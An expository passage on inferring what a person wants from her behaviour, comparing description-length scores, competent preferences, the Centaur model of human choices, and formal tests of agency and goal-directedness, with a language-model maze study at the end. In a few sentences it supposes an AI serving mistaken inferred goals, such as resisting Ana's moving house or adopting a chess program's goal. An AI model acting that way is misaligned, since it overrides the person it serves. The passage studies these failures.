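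A good model of people has to predict their conversations, so it also has to represent what they say they want. If researchers search the model for a person's wants using labels that record what people say, the feature that fits the labels best may represent those statements rather than the wants. With forecasts as optimistic as those of DellaVigna and Malmendier's gym members as a guide, researchers could find an accurate representation of what Ana says she wants and mistake it for a representation of what she wants.

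### Competent preferences

An observer can compare small models of a person with each other instead of searching one huge predictor. Steiner takes this approach in *Reducing Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Steiner calls a preference *competent* if modelling the person as an agent with that preference is very useful for predicting her.

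Suppose Ana says she prefers morning classes to evening ones. The preference is competent if assuming it lets an observer predict her choices in winter and summer, before and after a pay rise, and however a friend words the question. If her answer depends on which arguments she heard first, and the preference doesn't help explain anything else she does, it is incompetent, even if she states it firmly. The preference can still be competent if Ana has never managed to attend a morning class, because it explains how she has reacted to years of evening ones.

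One possible score for a model is its predictive usefulness over some period, measured in bits, minus the number of bits needed to write the model down. A bit is the information in one fair coin toss.

The approach requires much less than a complete theory of the person. Steiner compares inferred preferences to the ideal gas law, which physicists use under certain conditions without thinking it fundamental. Ana may have competent preferences for both exercise and rest, and these may conflict. But sometimes the evidence overwhelmingly favors one preference over another. In a well-known story, trainers rewarded dolphins with fish for each piece of litter they brought out of a pool, and the dolphins began to hoard litter and tear it into pieces. Assuming that the trainers wanted a clean pool would predict their behavior far better than assuming that they wanted small pieces of litter. In cases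 like this, the score gives a definite answer that matches common sense.

### Ana's evenings in bits

An invented example shows how the score works. The observer compares three models of whether Ana will go to the gym. The habit model, which uses the calendar, takes 20 bits to describe and is right on 85 percent of evenings. The agential model, in which she wants to be fit and weighs that against the effort, takes 60 bits and is right on 90 percent. The physiological model takes 2,000 bits and is right on 97 percent. A real model of a human body would be far longer, but a small number makes the comparison easier to follow.

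Someone who can only guess by tossing a coin needs one bit to record each evening. A model with accuracy p, which is always exactly as confident as it should be, reduces this to the binary entropy of p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The model therefore saves 1 − H(p) bits per evening. Its score is that saving times the number of evenings, minus the length of the model.

| Model | Accuracy | Length in bits | Bits saved per evening | Score after 200 evenings | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
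|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 85% | 20 | 0.390 | **58** | 370 | 3,882 |
| Agent | 90% | 60 | 0.531 | 46 | **471** | 5,250 |
| Physiology | 97% | 2,000 | 0.806 | −1,839 | −1,194 | **6,056** |

The coin toss is an easy baseline to beat, since Ana stays at home more often than she goes. A better baseline would lower all three scores by the same amount, so their order would not change.

The agential model overtakes the habit model after 284 evenings, a little over nine months. The physiological model overtakes the agential one after about 7,065 evenings, or 19 years. An observer who infers Ana's wants from the highest-scoring model would conclude that she has none in her first nine months at the gym, wants to be fit from then until about year 19, and has none after that, even though only the length of the record has changed.

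The first change is easy to defend, because nine months of evenings may be too little evidence to say that Ana wants anything, and a cautious observer would wait for more. The second is much harder to defend, because the observer has learned more about Ana and ended up with a model that no longer refers to her wants. A supporter of prediction can reply that the wants are still somewhere in the physiological model, but the observer then has to find them and can't use the score to do so.

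The table also leaves out a rival from the previous section, the account in which Ana wants to be unfit and mostly fails. It makes exactly the same predictions as the ordinary agential model. If reversing the two signs adds two bits to the description, the rival scores 469 after 1,000 evenings, compared with 471 for the ordinary model, and the difference is still two bits after 10,000. The difference in score between a habit and an agent can be hundreds of bits. Under the usual conversion, each bit doubles the odds, so the observer should consider it only four times as likely that Ana wants to be fit as that she wants to be unfit. Most people would want much better odds before letting an AI reorganise her life.

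### How the description language changes the result

The lengths in the table depend on the language the observer writes the models in. The agential model fits in sixty bits only if the language already has short expressions for persons, wants and gyms. The examples below show how the same three models, with the same accuracies, change in some other languages.

| Language | Lengths in bits (habit, agent, physiology) | Model with the highest score |
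|---|---|---|
| As above | 20, 60, 2,000 | Habit up to 284 evenings, then agent, then physiology after 7,065 |
| Very short expressions for beliefs and wants | 20, 30, 2,000 | Habit up to 71 evenings, then agent, then physiology after 7,174 |
| No ready-made expressions for beliefs and wants | 20, 900, 2,000 | Habit up to 4,766 evenings, then physiology |
| Ready-made physiology | 20, 60, 130 | Habit up to 265 evenings, then physiology |

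In the last two languages, the agential model never has the highest score, however long the observer watches. If the other two models have the same lengths as in the first row, this is true whenever the agential model is longer than about 691 bits.

A capable AI could realistically have a language with physiology built in. If it has learned how human bodies work from millions of other people, its physiological model of Ana only has to add the details in which she differs from them. The best model might then include her wants over only a narrow range of evidence, or not at all. But an AI that has learned as much about human psychology would also have short descriptions of agents, so the outcome depends on what else it has learned.

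The choice of language stops mattering once the record is long enough, which is the standard answer to worries about that choice. A program of fixed length can translate descriptions from one general-purpose programming language into another, so changing the language changes a model's length by at most the length of that program. The bits saved by a better model keep growing with the data, so with enough evenings every language puts the same model first. In Ana's case, that model is the physiological one in every row of the table, and it contains no wants.

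### Limiting the contest to agents

The obvious fix is to compare only agential models. This excludes the habit and physiological models, and the observer infers Ana's wants from the best remaining model. Steiner in effect does this, since only an agential model can attribute preferences to her. He admits that he has no full definition of agential models.

A loose definition of an agent would allow the greedy account from the previous section, in which Ana never makes a mistake, while a strict one might exclude the model with two drives, which may be the best description of her. The observer can't use the score to choose between definitions, because it only compares models the observer has already allowed. A rough definition may still be good enough in easy cases. For example, the dolphin trainers want a clean pool under almost any reasonable definition of an agent.

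The observer also has to count as options only the things Ana could actually choose, given what she knows. Some sequence of movements that her body could physically make would result in a cure for cancer. A model that treated every possible movement as an option would imply that she is indifferent to cancer, because she doesn't make those movements. A human observer can identify most of Ana's real options by common sense, but someone has to give an AI this knowledge or find a way for the AI to learn it.

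### Whose resources set the limit

The intentional stance is efficient for people, who have small working memories and need answers quickly. Other models would be efficient for a predictor with more memory and better instruments. Ana's trainer cannot measure her hormones every evening, so the physiological model is useless to him however short it is. If her watch measured them and sent the readings to an AI, the AI could use that model. The score as defined also accounts for a model's length but not how long it takes to run, so it may rank first a model that nobody could run in time.

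One reply is to limit the predictor to human-level resources. People could then use the winning model, and it would probably contain beliefs and desires. But human limits don't single out one model either. People's psychological theories about each other have changed over the centuries, while their brains have changed very little. An AI trained to predict under human limits might also develop an efficient psychology that no human society has ever used. And an observer would choose human limits for a reason that has little to do with prediction, which is to find what Ana wants in the sense in which people understand wanting. That aim already assumes something about which model is right.

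### Predictable wants and important wants

A preference can greatly improve predictions of a person's behavior even if it hardly matters to that person. Suppose Ana always takes the same locker. Assuming that she likes it might save half a bit per visit, or 250 bits over 500 visits. Suppose she also wants to make peace with her sister, whom she has phoned twice in ten years. Including that want in the model would save at most a few bits in predicting the calls. If describing the want takes more bits than that, the model with the best score will include her liking for the locker but leave out her wish to make peace with her sister.

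Steiner recognises that competence is different from importance. People may care deeply about something while being unsure exactly what it is, and they may be quite consistent about trivial purchases. But he adds that a supposed preference can only be so important if it is basically useless for predicting the person. This is reasonable, because if Ana cares about her sister, that should make a difference somewhere, such as in how she would react to news that her sister was ill.

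The reply works only if the data include such situations, and a log of ordinary evenings contains almost none. An observer could add hypothetical cases or give rare events more weight than common ones. The weights would then determine whether the sister counts for more than the locker, and to choose them the observer would need a view about what is important in Ana's life, which the score does not include.

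### Centaur and its predictions

In an early test of how well a model can predict human choices, a 2021 study by Joshua Peterson and others trained a neural network on people's choices in about 13,000 problems involving risk. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed.

In 2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduced a much broader model, Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues transcribed 160 psychological experiments into ordinary language. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants, who did tasks such as playing slot machines, memorising sequences and sorting objects into categories. To make Centaur, the researchers took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the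 adjustable numbers in a network), and trained it further to predict the participants' choices. They trained it on 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and kept the rest for testing.

Centaur predicted the new participants better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. Its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the choices people actually make, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur therefore gave the actual choice a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 64 percent, and the specialised models gave it about 57 percent.

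Centaur's advantage extended to some unfamiliar experiments. When the researchers replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 against 0.61 for the specialised model. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* also reports 0.42 against 0.98 for a task with three slot machines instead of two. Centaur predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did (1.65 against 1.92), although its extra training included no experiments on logical reasoning.

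These tests measure prediction without subtracting the size of the model. Researchers usually consider this fair, because a model that had only memorised its training data would do badly on new people. The score for competent preferences does subtract size, and Centaur would do very badly on it. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out that Centaur has 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, while the data consist of about 10 million choices of at most 5 bits each. They put the ratio of model to data at 14 million, but those figures give about 22,000, which is still very large.

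Suppose the observer counts only the parameters that Binz and colleagues added to Llama, which amount to 0.15 percent of the original. At 16 bits each, they take up about 1.7 billion bits. An improvement of 0.13 nats over the specialised models is about 0.19 bits per choice, or about 2 million bits if it held across the whole dataset. The added parameters would therefore take up more than 800 times as many bits as they saved.

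File size is a crude measure of complexity, however. A shorter description might compress the parameters, or give the training procedure and let the receiver run it as the data arrive. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models on Psych-101 and found that a much smaller one, with 0.6 billion parameters, could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants. Whether the observer counts Llama's size as part of the model's complexity still matters more than any of this. If Llama is taken as given, it acts as the description language, which developers built from a vast amount of human writing. If its size is counted, nothing learned from 10 million choices could make up for it.

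### What the predictions rest on

Some of Centaur's critics think its predictions rely largely on patterns in the order of people's choices. For example, people may tend to repeat their last response or to alternate, and a model can use either tendency to predict their next choice without understanding the task.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu) reports that Centaur beat specialised models even without a description of the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always press J. It beat them on two when they left only the sequence of past choices. But it predicted significantly better with the original text, so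 it was also using some of the information they had removed.

Oh and Gobet tested their own smaller models, which are related to Centaur, across 27 experiments. When they masked what participants saw and what feedback they received, the models lost 75.7 percent of the information they had learned and did worse than chance. This is strong evidence that past choices alone do not explain the success of such models, though it does not come from Centaur itself.

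Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines, one of which pays out more often until the odds suddenly reverse. A model that predicts people will repeat their last choice is right on most trials, but when it plays by itself, it tends to stay with the same machine after the reversal. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama, but when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. The choices it predicted came from a simple simulated learner, so this part of the study does not directly compare Centaur with people.

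The habit model of Ana has the same weakness, since it would keep predicting visits to her gym after the gym had closed. Binz and colleagues did let Centaur play another slot-machine task by itself, and it earned about as many points as people did and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's choices in that task changed from trial to trial in substantially different ways from people's. Centaur could match people's averages without matching the pattern of choices behind them, but the two groups of researchers also disagree about whether it explores as people do.

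### Whether better prediction made wants clearer

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that a model can predict behaviour successfully without explaining it. Orr and colleagues add that Centaur could probably learn any regular pattern of behaviour, including ones that no serious theory of the mind allows, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. By the same reasoning, it could learn to predict people who consistently worked against their own aims. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) notes that the internal parts of such models do not map cleanly onto psychological concepts such as working memory. Researchers may yet find parts that represent what a person wants, but accurate predictions do not show which parts those would be.

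A good predictor has sometimes helped people build a clearer model. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formal model and examined the choices that Centaur predicted correctly but the formal model did not. In those cases, participants had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised model that took a weighted average of the two rules fitted as well as Centaur (71.7 against 72.5, where lower is better), and a person could understand it.

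This improves our understanding of how people decide, but all the models assumed that participants wanted the better-rated product. Many of the experiments in Psych-101 even gave participants an explicit goal, such as winning as many points as possible. A predictor's success in these experiments is little evidence that it could discover a goal nobody had stated.

Peterson's network bears more directly on what people want. According to Oh and Gobet, it recovered the S-shaped curve that prospect theory, a leading account of risky choice, uses to relate gains and losses to their value for a person. It also showed that the value people place on an outcome depends on the context in ways the theories had not described. Better prediction therefore confirmed part of an existing account of what people value, but also made it harder to say what they value independently of the situation.

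## Choosing the model that contains an agent

An observer who compares only agential models of Ana has to know which models count as agential, or which part of one huge model is the agent. Researchers have proposed several tests for this. Some are structural criteria, which concern how a system is organised rather than how well a model predicts it. Others measure how much attributing a goal to the system improves prediction.

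### Scoring a goal by how well someone achieves it

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), written by three participants in an AI safety training programme, describes an AI made of separate parts. One part learns a model of the world only to predict observations. Another searches that model for a particular human, the operator, and infers her utility function, which here assigns values to whole sequences of world states. A third part starts planning only when the inferred utility function is good enough. The design simplifies PreDCA, a more rigorous proposal by Vanessa Kosoy.

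The test of agency in this design measures competence. It starts from a utility function U and the policy that the operator follows. The AI puts random policies in her place in the world model and works out how often one of them would get more expected utility than hers. Her intelligence with respect to U is then

g = −log₂ (probability that a random policy does better by U)

If one random policy in 1,024 would make Ana fitter than her own policy does, her g for the goal of being fit is 10. Each candidate utility function gets a weight proportional to

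2^(g − K(U))

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. A goal gains weight if the operator is good at achieving it and loses weight if it takes long to describe. The authors expect this to cope well with human mistakes. A missed Thursday lowers Ana's g a little, whereas a goal with a special exception for that Thursday would need a longer description.

The formula also separates wanting to be fit from wanting to be unfit more clearly than the description-length score, which left them only two bits apart. Nearly every random policy would make Ana less fit than her own does, so her g for the goal of being unfit is close to zero. The account in which she wants to be fit now leads by about 12 bits, or roughly 4,000 to 1.

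A commenter asked how the proposal avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a person's behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to tell wants from mistakes. A co-author replied that the proposal uses a prior that favours more intelligent agents, which amounts to assuming that people are good at getting what they want. This assumption is fairly natural, but it is normative, meaning a premise about a person's real wants that can't come from observation alone.

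The formula can also misidentify what a person wants. If Ana lapses often, she may be much better at resting than at getting fit, and the formula would then favour rest. The paper acknowledges that people might turn out to have very low intelligence when measured by the utility functions they would endorse. It suggests that people are more likely to be fairly good at maximising something close to what they want, but says this might need an empirical test.

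A goal can also get a high weight by fitting the record too closely. For example, a utility function could count how many of 200 evenings Ana spends exactly as the log shows. No policy does better than hers, so on a literal reading g is infinite. If ties count too, g is 200, because a policy that tosses a coin each evening reproduces the whole log with probability 2^−200. With the numbers from the previous section, the habit model can compress the log to about 142 bits, so K is about 142 and g − K is about 58. If being fit has a g of 10 and a K of 30, its g − K is −20, so it gets far less weight than a goal that only restates what she did.

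Changing what counts as a random policy helps, but not enough in this example. If short programs are more likely than long ones, a random policy might reproduce Ana's log with probability about 2^−142. The exponent for the absurd goal then falls to about zero, which is still higher than −20.

### Keeping out the chess program

The world model will contain many candidates besides the operator. Suppose a human has a g of 10 for a utility function that takes 30 bits to describe. A chess program has a g of 40, because only about one random policy in a trillion would do better at chess, and its goal takes 25 bits to describe. The human's goal gets a weight of 2^−20 and the program's gets 2^15, which is 2^35, or about 34 billion, times greater. Even if the human's goal took no bits to describe, the program's would have 32 times the weight. An AI that adopted the goal with the greatest weight would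 pursue the chess program's goal.

*Finding Goals in the World Model* lists chess programs and evolution among the things that might outscore people. It suggests that the weight should rise with g only up to a point and then fall, since people are intelligent but imperfect. It also questions whether g and K should count equally, and proposes setting the balance by trying the method on simpler agents. A limit on g would exclude the chess program, but not the gym company, or Ana together with her phone, if these pursue their goals about as competently as a person does.

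The main filter is a classifier that recognises the operator. A commenter asked why the AI can't look up the operator's preferences in its world model if it can find her there. A co-author replied that the measure g depends on what a computation achieves, whatever its internal structure, so it should still work if the AI represents people in a way no human would recognise. That would be an advantage if the AI's own concepts didn't include wants.

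But using the measure requires listing the computations in the world model and replacing one of them with random alternatives. The paper gives no way to do this for a neural network, and it tests the method only on a very small example, with short lists of possible goals, policies and environments. Kosoy's theory deals with the problem in principle by counting a computation as running if what the AI knows about the world rules out any other output from that computation.

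PreDCA adds a filter that keeps only agents who helped bring the AI into existence, which leaves the classifier fewer candidates to consider. The filter excludes a chess program on a stranger's phone, because it had no part in building the AI. It keeps the company that trained the AI, along with its investors and engineers, and arguably evolution, which produced the engineers. But Ana may only have bought the finished product. If buying it doesn't count as helping to cause it, the filter would remove Ana, the person the AI is supposed to serve.

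### Agents and devices

A test can also include the possibility that a system has no goals. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) call a system a device if an observer describes it by how it responds to inputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by what it is trying to optimise. Any system can be described either way, so they calculate which description better explains its behaviour.

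An observer first assigns a probability to the system's behaviour under each possible device and takes a weighted average of those probabilities. The observer does the same for possible agents, each of which has a utility function and takes the best action most of the time, but some other action with probability ε. The observer then starts from even odds between devices and agents and updates those odds on what the system did. The result depends on which devices and agents the observer considers and how likely the observer thinks each one is beforehand.

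A thermostat is a borderline case of an agent, because a description of its responses ("if it's too cold, start heating") is about as short as a description of its goal ("keep the temperature near the target"). The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a clearer case of an agent, because describing its responses would take a huge list of numbers, while its goal is to win.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They compared a device that could react only to the cell in front of it and its last move with an agent that could have any of the four balloons as its goal. Lower numbers in the table mean better predictions, and the odds are calculated from the difference between them.

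| What the triangle did | Device (−ln probability) | Agent (−ln probability) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, about 12 to 1 |
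| Headed for one balloon, then another; agents keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device, about a trillion to 1 |
| The same path; agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent, about 700 trillion to 1 |

The method tolerates considerable clumsiness, as the 66-step route shows. The last two rows matter more for Ana because they show that the verdict on a single path reverses when the observer allows agents to change goals. Ana trains on Mondays and rests after long Thursdays. An observer who assumes that an agent has one fixed goal could conclude from this that she is a device, while an observer who allows two drives could see the same evenings as strong evidence of agency.

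Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs, and in the experiment they also supply the layout of the grid and the list of possible goals. Their method can be used to infer which balloon the triangle is probably heading for, but not to discover that the triangle has a goal that isn't on the list.

The calculation also doesn't always separate a goal from its opposite. It averages over every value of ε from 0 to 1, so it includes agents who nearly always choose badly. If Ana can only train or rest, wanting to be fit with an ε of 0.1 predicts the same evenings as wanting to be unfit with an ε of 0.9, and averaging over all values of ε gives the two goals exactly equal scores. An observer could break the tie by allowing only values of ε below one half, but that again assumes Ana is competent.

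The comparison becomes less clear when the set of devices is widened to include any computer program, because a program can contain a complete planner with a goal. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of the planner's code, which limits how strong the evidence for agency can be. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs as well as long ones. But their comparison doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest, for example, doubling the penalty on the length of the agent's utility function. Whether a system counts as an agent could depend on that adjustment.

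### Whether the system would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They object that a method which considers only what a system actually does could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock were the right size to block a pipe. The rock's behaviour would be ideal for someone who wants less water to flow, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

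The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. An experimenter then changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse starts going left, its choice depends on where that choice would lead.

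The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. The mouse adapts when the ice becomes more slippery, which might suggest that it cares about its position. To test this, the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese independent of position and changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts, it cared about position only as a way to get cheese.

A similar experiment could show whether Ana wants fitness for itself or only to please her doctor. The experimenter would arrange for the doctor to stop caring how fit she is, and make sure Ana knew. If she still changed her routine when a different kind of exercise became more effective, she would want fitness for itself. That change would also count against the calendar model, which predicts that her routine would stay the same. This experiment is more informative than any log of ordinary evenings.

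By this test, an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process as part of the agent for most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), because the trained policy alone usually does not adapt. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their direction from whatever made them.

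Under five assumptions, the procedure provably identifies who is making decisions and what each decision-maker values. Two of these are that every agent chooses optimally after every change the experimenter makes, and that the experimenter can set each relationship between variables freely, with the agents aware of it. Both may fail for Ana. If she kept going to a gym that no longer made her fitter, she might be acting from habit, or she might not believe what she had been told. An observer who assumes that she chooses optimally has to rule out both explanations and find something else that she wants from the gym.

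Several agents can also pass the test at once. The gym company would change its contracts if members started to respond differently to prices, so it is as good a candidate as Ana. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case in machine learning, a system in which a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose what to do. When the model includes all the variables, their procedure finds two agents, an actor that wants to take the action the critic rates highest and a critic that wants its ratings to be accurate. When the model includes fewer variables, the procedure finds one agent that wants reward. They accept both descriptions as accurate. By the same reasoning, Ana's drives and Ana herself could all be agents, and an AI could not use the test to decide which of them to serve.

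### How much a goal predicts

Two of the same researchers later helped develop a measure of how goal-directed a system is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that the earlier procedure needs someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", the settings that fix how other variables behave. It shows that essentially the same model of a mouse contains an agent with those labels and no agent without them. The paper's own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, makes exact Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that the goal helps to predict the system.

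The observer starts with a utility function and works out what someone pursuing it would do at every level of competence. For each level, the observer chooses the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the person. When there is a single decision, the policy makes the probability of each action proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β sets the level of competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. The observer picks the β that best predicts the real behaviour, takes the average log probability it gives to the actions, and subtracts what uniform guessing would get.

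Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, and cheese is worth 1 to it and no cheese −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. If Ana does what the goal of fitness recommends on 90 percent of evenings, she scores about 0.37. That is 0.53 bits, the same amount the agential model saved per evening in the previous section. But MacDermott and colleagues give no credit to the calendar or the physiological model, however well they predict.

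The measure has some sensible properties. Multiplying a utility function by two does not change the score, and no system scores above zero for a goal it cannot influence. But a utility function and its negative always score the same, because β can be negative. A mouse that reliably avoids cheese therefore scores as goal-directed towards cheese as one that reliably finds it. MacDermott and colleagues note that systems that do worse than chance could get negative scores, but they leave this out for simplicity. With that change, the measure would distinguish wanting to be fit from wanting to be unfit by assuming that people do better than chance at what they want.

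When the observer doesn't know the utility function, the measure takes the highest score that any function in a chosen class achieves. The function with that score may not describe the system's actual goal. In a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for reaching a goal region and varied the region's length from one to four squares. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four, because a larger target is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. Using a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function still gave scores between 32 and 36. The policy always went to the nearest squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares explained it better than the true one did.

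The same is true of Ana's evenings. If she always goes to the nearest gym, which is on Mill Road, "wants to be at the gym on Mill Road" makes a narrower prediction than "wants to be fit", so it can score higher. An AI that relied on the score might resist her moving house.

A theorem in the paper shows that finding the want behind the behaviour is harder still. If a system's decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the outcome. If Ana's evenings affect her fitness only through how often she trains, she will seem to want training at least as much as fitness. MacDermott and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an observer can find evidence of a goal without looking far into the future. But it is a serious limitation for an assistant deciding whether to offer Ana a better way to get fit.

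The observer also chooses the variables. If the class of utility functions is broad enough, every system without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. This is the greedy account again, in which Ana wants whatever she does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by excluding her actions from the variables that the utility function can depend on. But leaving out too many variables can hide a goal. If nobody measures whether Ana meets her sister at the gym, the score cannot show that meeting her is a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goals, not as evidence that there are none.

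### Whether the beliefs hold together

The same paper mentions an approach based on internal states. In 2021, Martin Biehl, Nathaniel Virgo and Simon McGregor studied when an observer can interpret a physical system as reasoning about its surroundings. Biehl and Virgo took up the same question in 2022 for simple machines whose output depends only on their current state. Such a machine counts as an agent if an observer can interpret its states as beliefs about hidden facts in a decision problem that the machine is solving.

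This condition on beliefs is demanding. If a state of Ana's brain represents the belief that the gym is open, seeing a closed sign should move her to a state that represents doubt. An observer could use this condition to reject many careless stories about her, but only after drawing a boundary around Ana and identifying her internal states, which requires much more than an attendance log.

Consistency also does little to narrow down what a person wants. Even if an observer finds a set of beliefs for Ana that change as they should, those beliefs are consistent with her wanting nothing. The interpretation in which she is unsure and the one in which she is confident could both pass the test as well. Finding one consistent interpretation shows that Ana could be that kind of agent, but the observer would need a further reason to prefer it to the others.

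### The missing cheese

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. Its first example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Every route is equally good, so an observer can't tell a search for cheese from aimless wandering. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse is pursuing the black hole depends on how the observer sets up the model.

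If the maze has no cheese, a score of zero misleads anyone who takes it to mean that the mouse wants nothing. This is less of a problem for MacDermott and colleagues, who treat the score as a measure of evidence. The experimenter could also add cheese to the maze, just as an observer who learns nothing about Ana's wants during a week when every gym is closed can wait for one to open.

It is harder to determine how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat now, or to claim the cheese and eat later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how an observer could distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition added. An experimenter could settle some of these questions by swapping the cheese for another piece or for pure protein, but there would always be further distinctions to test.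 Similarly, Ana may want to be fit, to be fit before the summer, or to be fitter than her brother.

They also object to treating the rest of the world as a fixed background for one agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Similarly, the gym company writes its contracts with members' lapses in mind, and members like Ana choose among those contracts.

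Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside a system does not help much in identifying its goals. A mouse may be searching for cheese even if it represents only something yellow, and different systems could pursue the same goal by different internal means. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, though they allow that the result may be due to the kind of classifier they used. The experiment is weak evidence about wants in any case, because sorting points into two groups is a very minimal goal and the classifier was given only the networks' weights, not their activity.

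Some researchers conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and the model someone uses to study it. They would prefer to observe how AI systems behave in realistic simulations, without first attributing goals to them.

The best reply is that a measurement can depend on a choice of model and still be objective once someone has made that choice. Anyone who uses the same variables and the same utility function will calculate 0.19 for the mouse that finds its cheese 80 percent of the time. Dennett took a similar view of the intentional stance. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to treating the measures as useful tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. This reply justifies comparing systems under agreed conditions, but it doesn't help an AI decide whether to model Ana as wanting fitness, training or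 the gym on Mill Road, because that decision is part of choosing the model.

### Looking inside a language model agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, and looked for beliefs and plans inside it. The model saw a complete map of a maze as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 300 mazes, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares.

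The model chose an optimal move 97.3 percent of the time in the smallest mazes and 78.7 percent in the largest. Its accuracy fell from 100 percent with no obstacles to 66.6 percent with the densest walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that is trying to reach the goal but has limited ability.

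When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In mazes with two equally short routes, the model collected a useless key on one of them 67.3 percent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of those runs, compared with 75.5 percent in matching mazes without a key.

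Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training data, and that this association interferes with its task. One could equally say that the model weakly wants keys. Similarly, when Ana stays on the sofa, an observer can treat this as a lapse or as a second want.

To find out how the model represented the maze, the researchers trained classifiers called probes on the activity in its middle layers. The best probe identified what was in each cell about 70 percent of the time. It found the goal square in 83 to 99 percent of cases, but often marked neighbouring cells as the goal too. Another probe, used to detect the model's plan, predicted the next move 66.5 percent of the time just before the model answered, against 25 percent by chance. Before the model had reasoned about its move, a probe predicted all of the next five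 moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases, against 0.1 percent by chance.

The researchers then checked the model's moves against the maze as the probe decoded it. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the decoded one. They take this to mean that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. An observer of Ana lacks this kind of evidence, which could distinguish a false belief from a weak desire.

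However, the evidence is limited because two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so some wrong moves would match the decoded maze by luck. The model's moves also fitted the real maze better overall (about 87 percent) than the decoded one (82.5 percent). The fit improved when the researchers accepted several likely positions for the model and the goal, but this probably also makes more moves count as correct.

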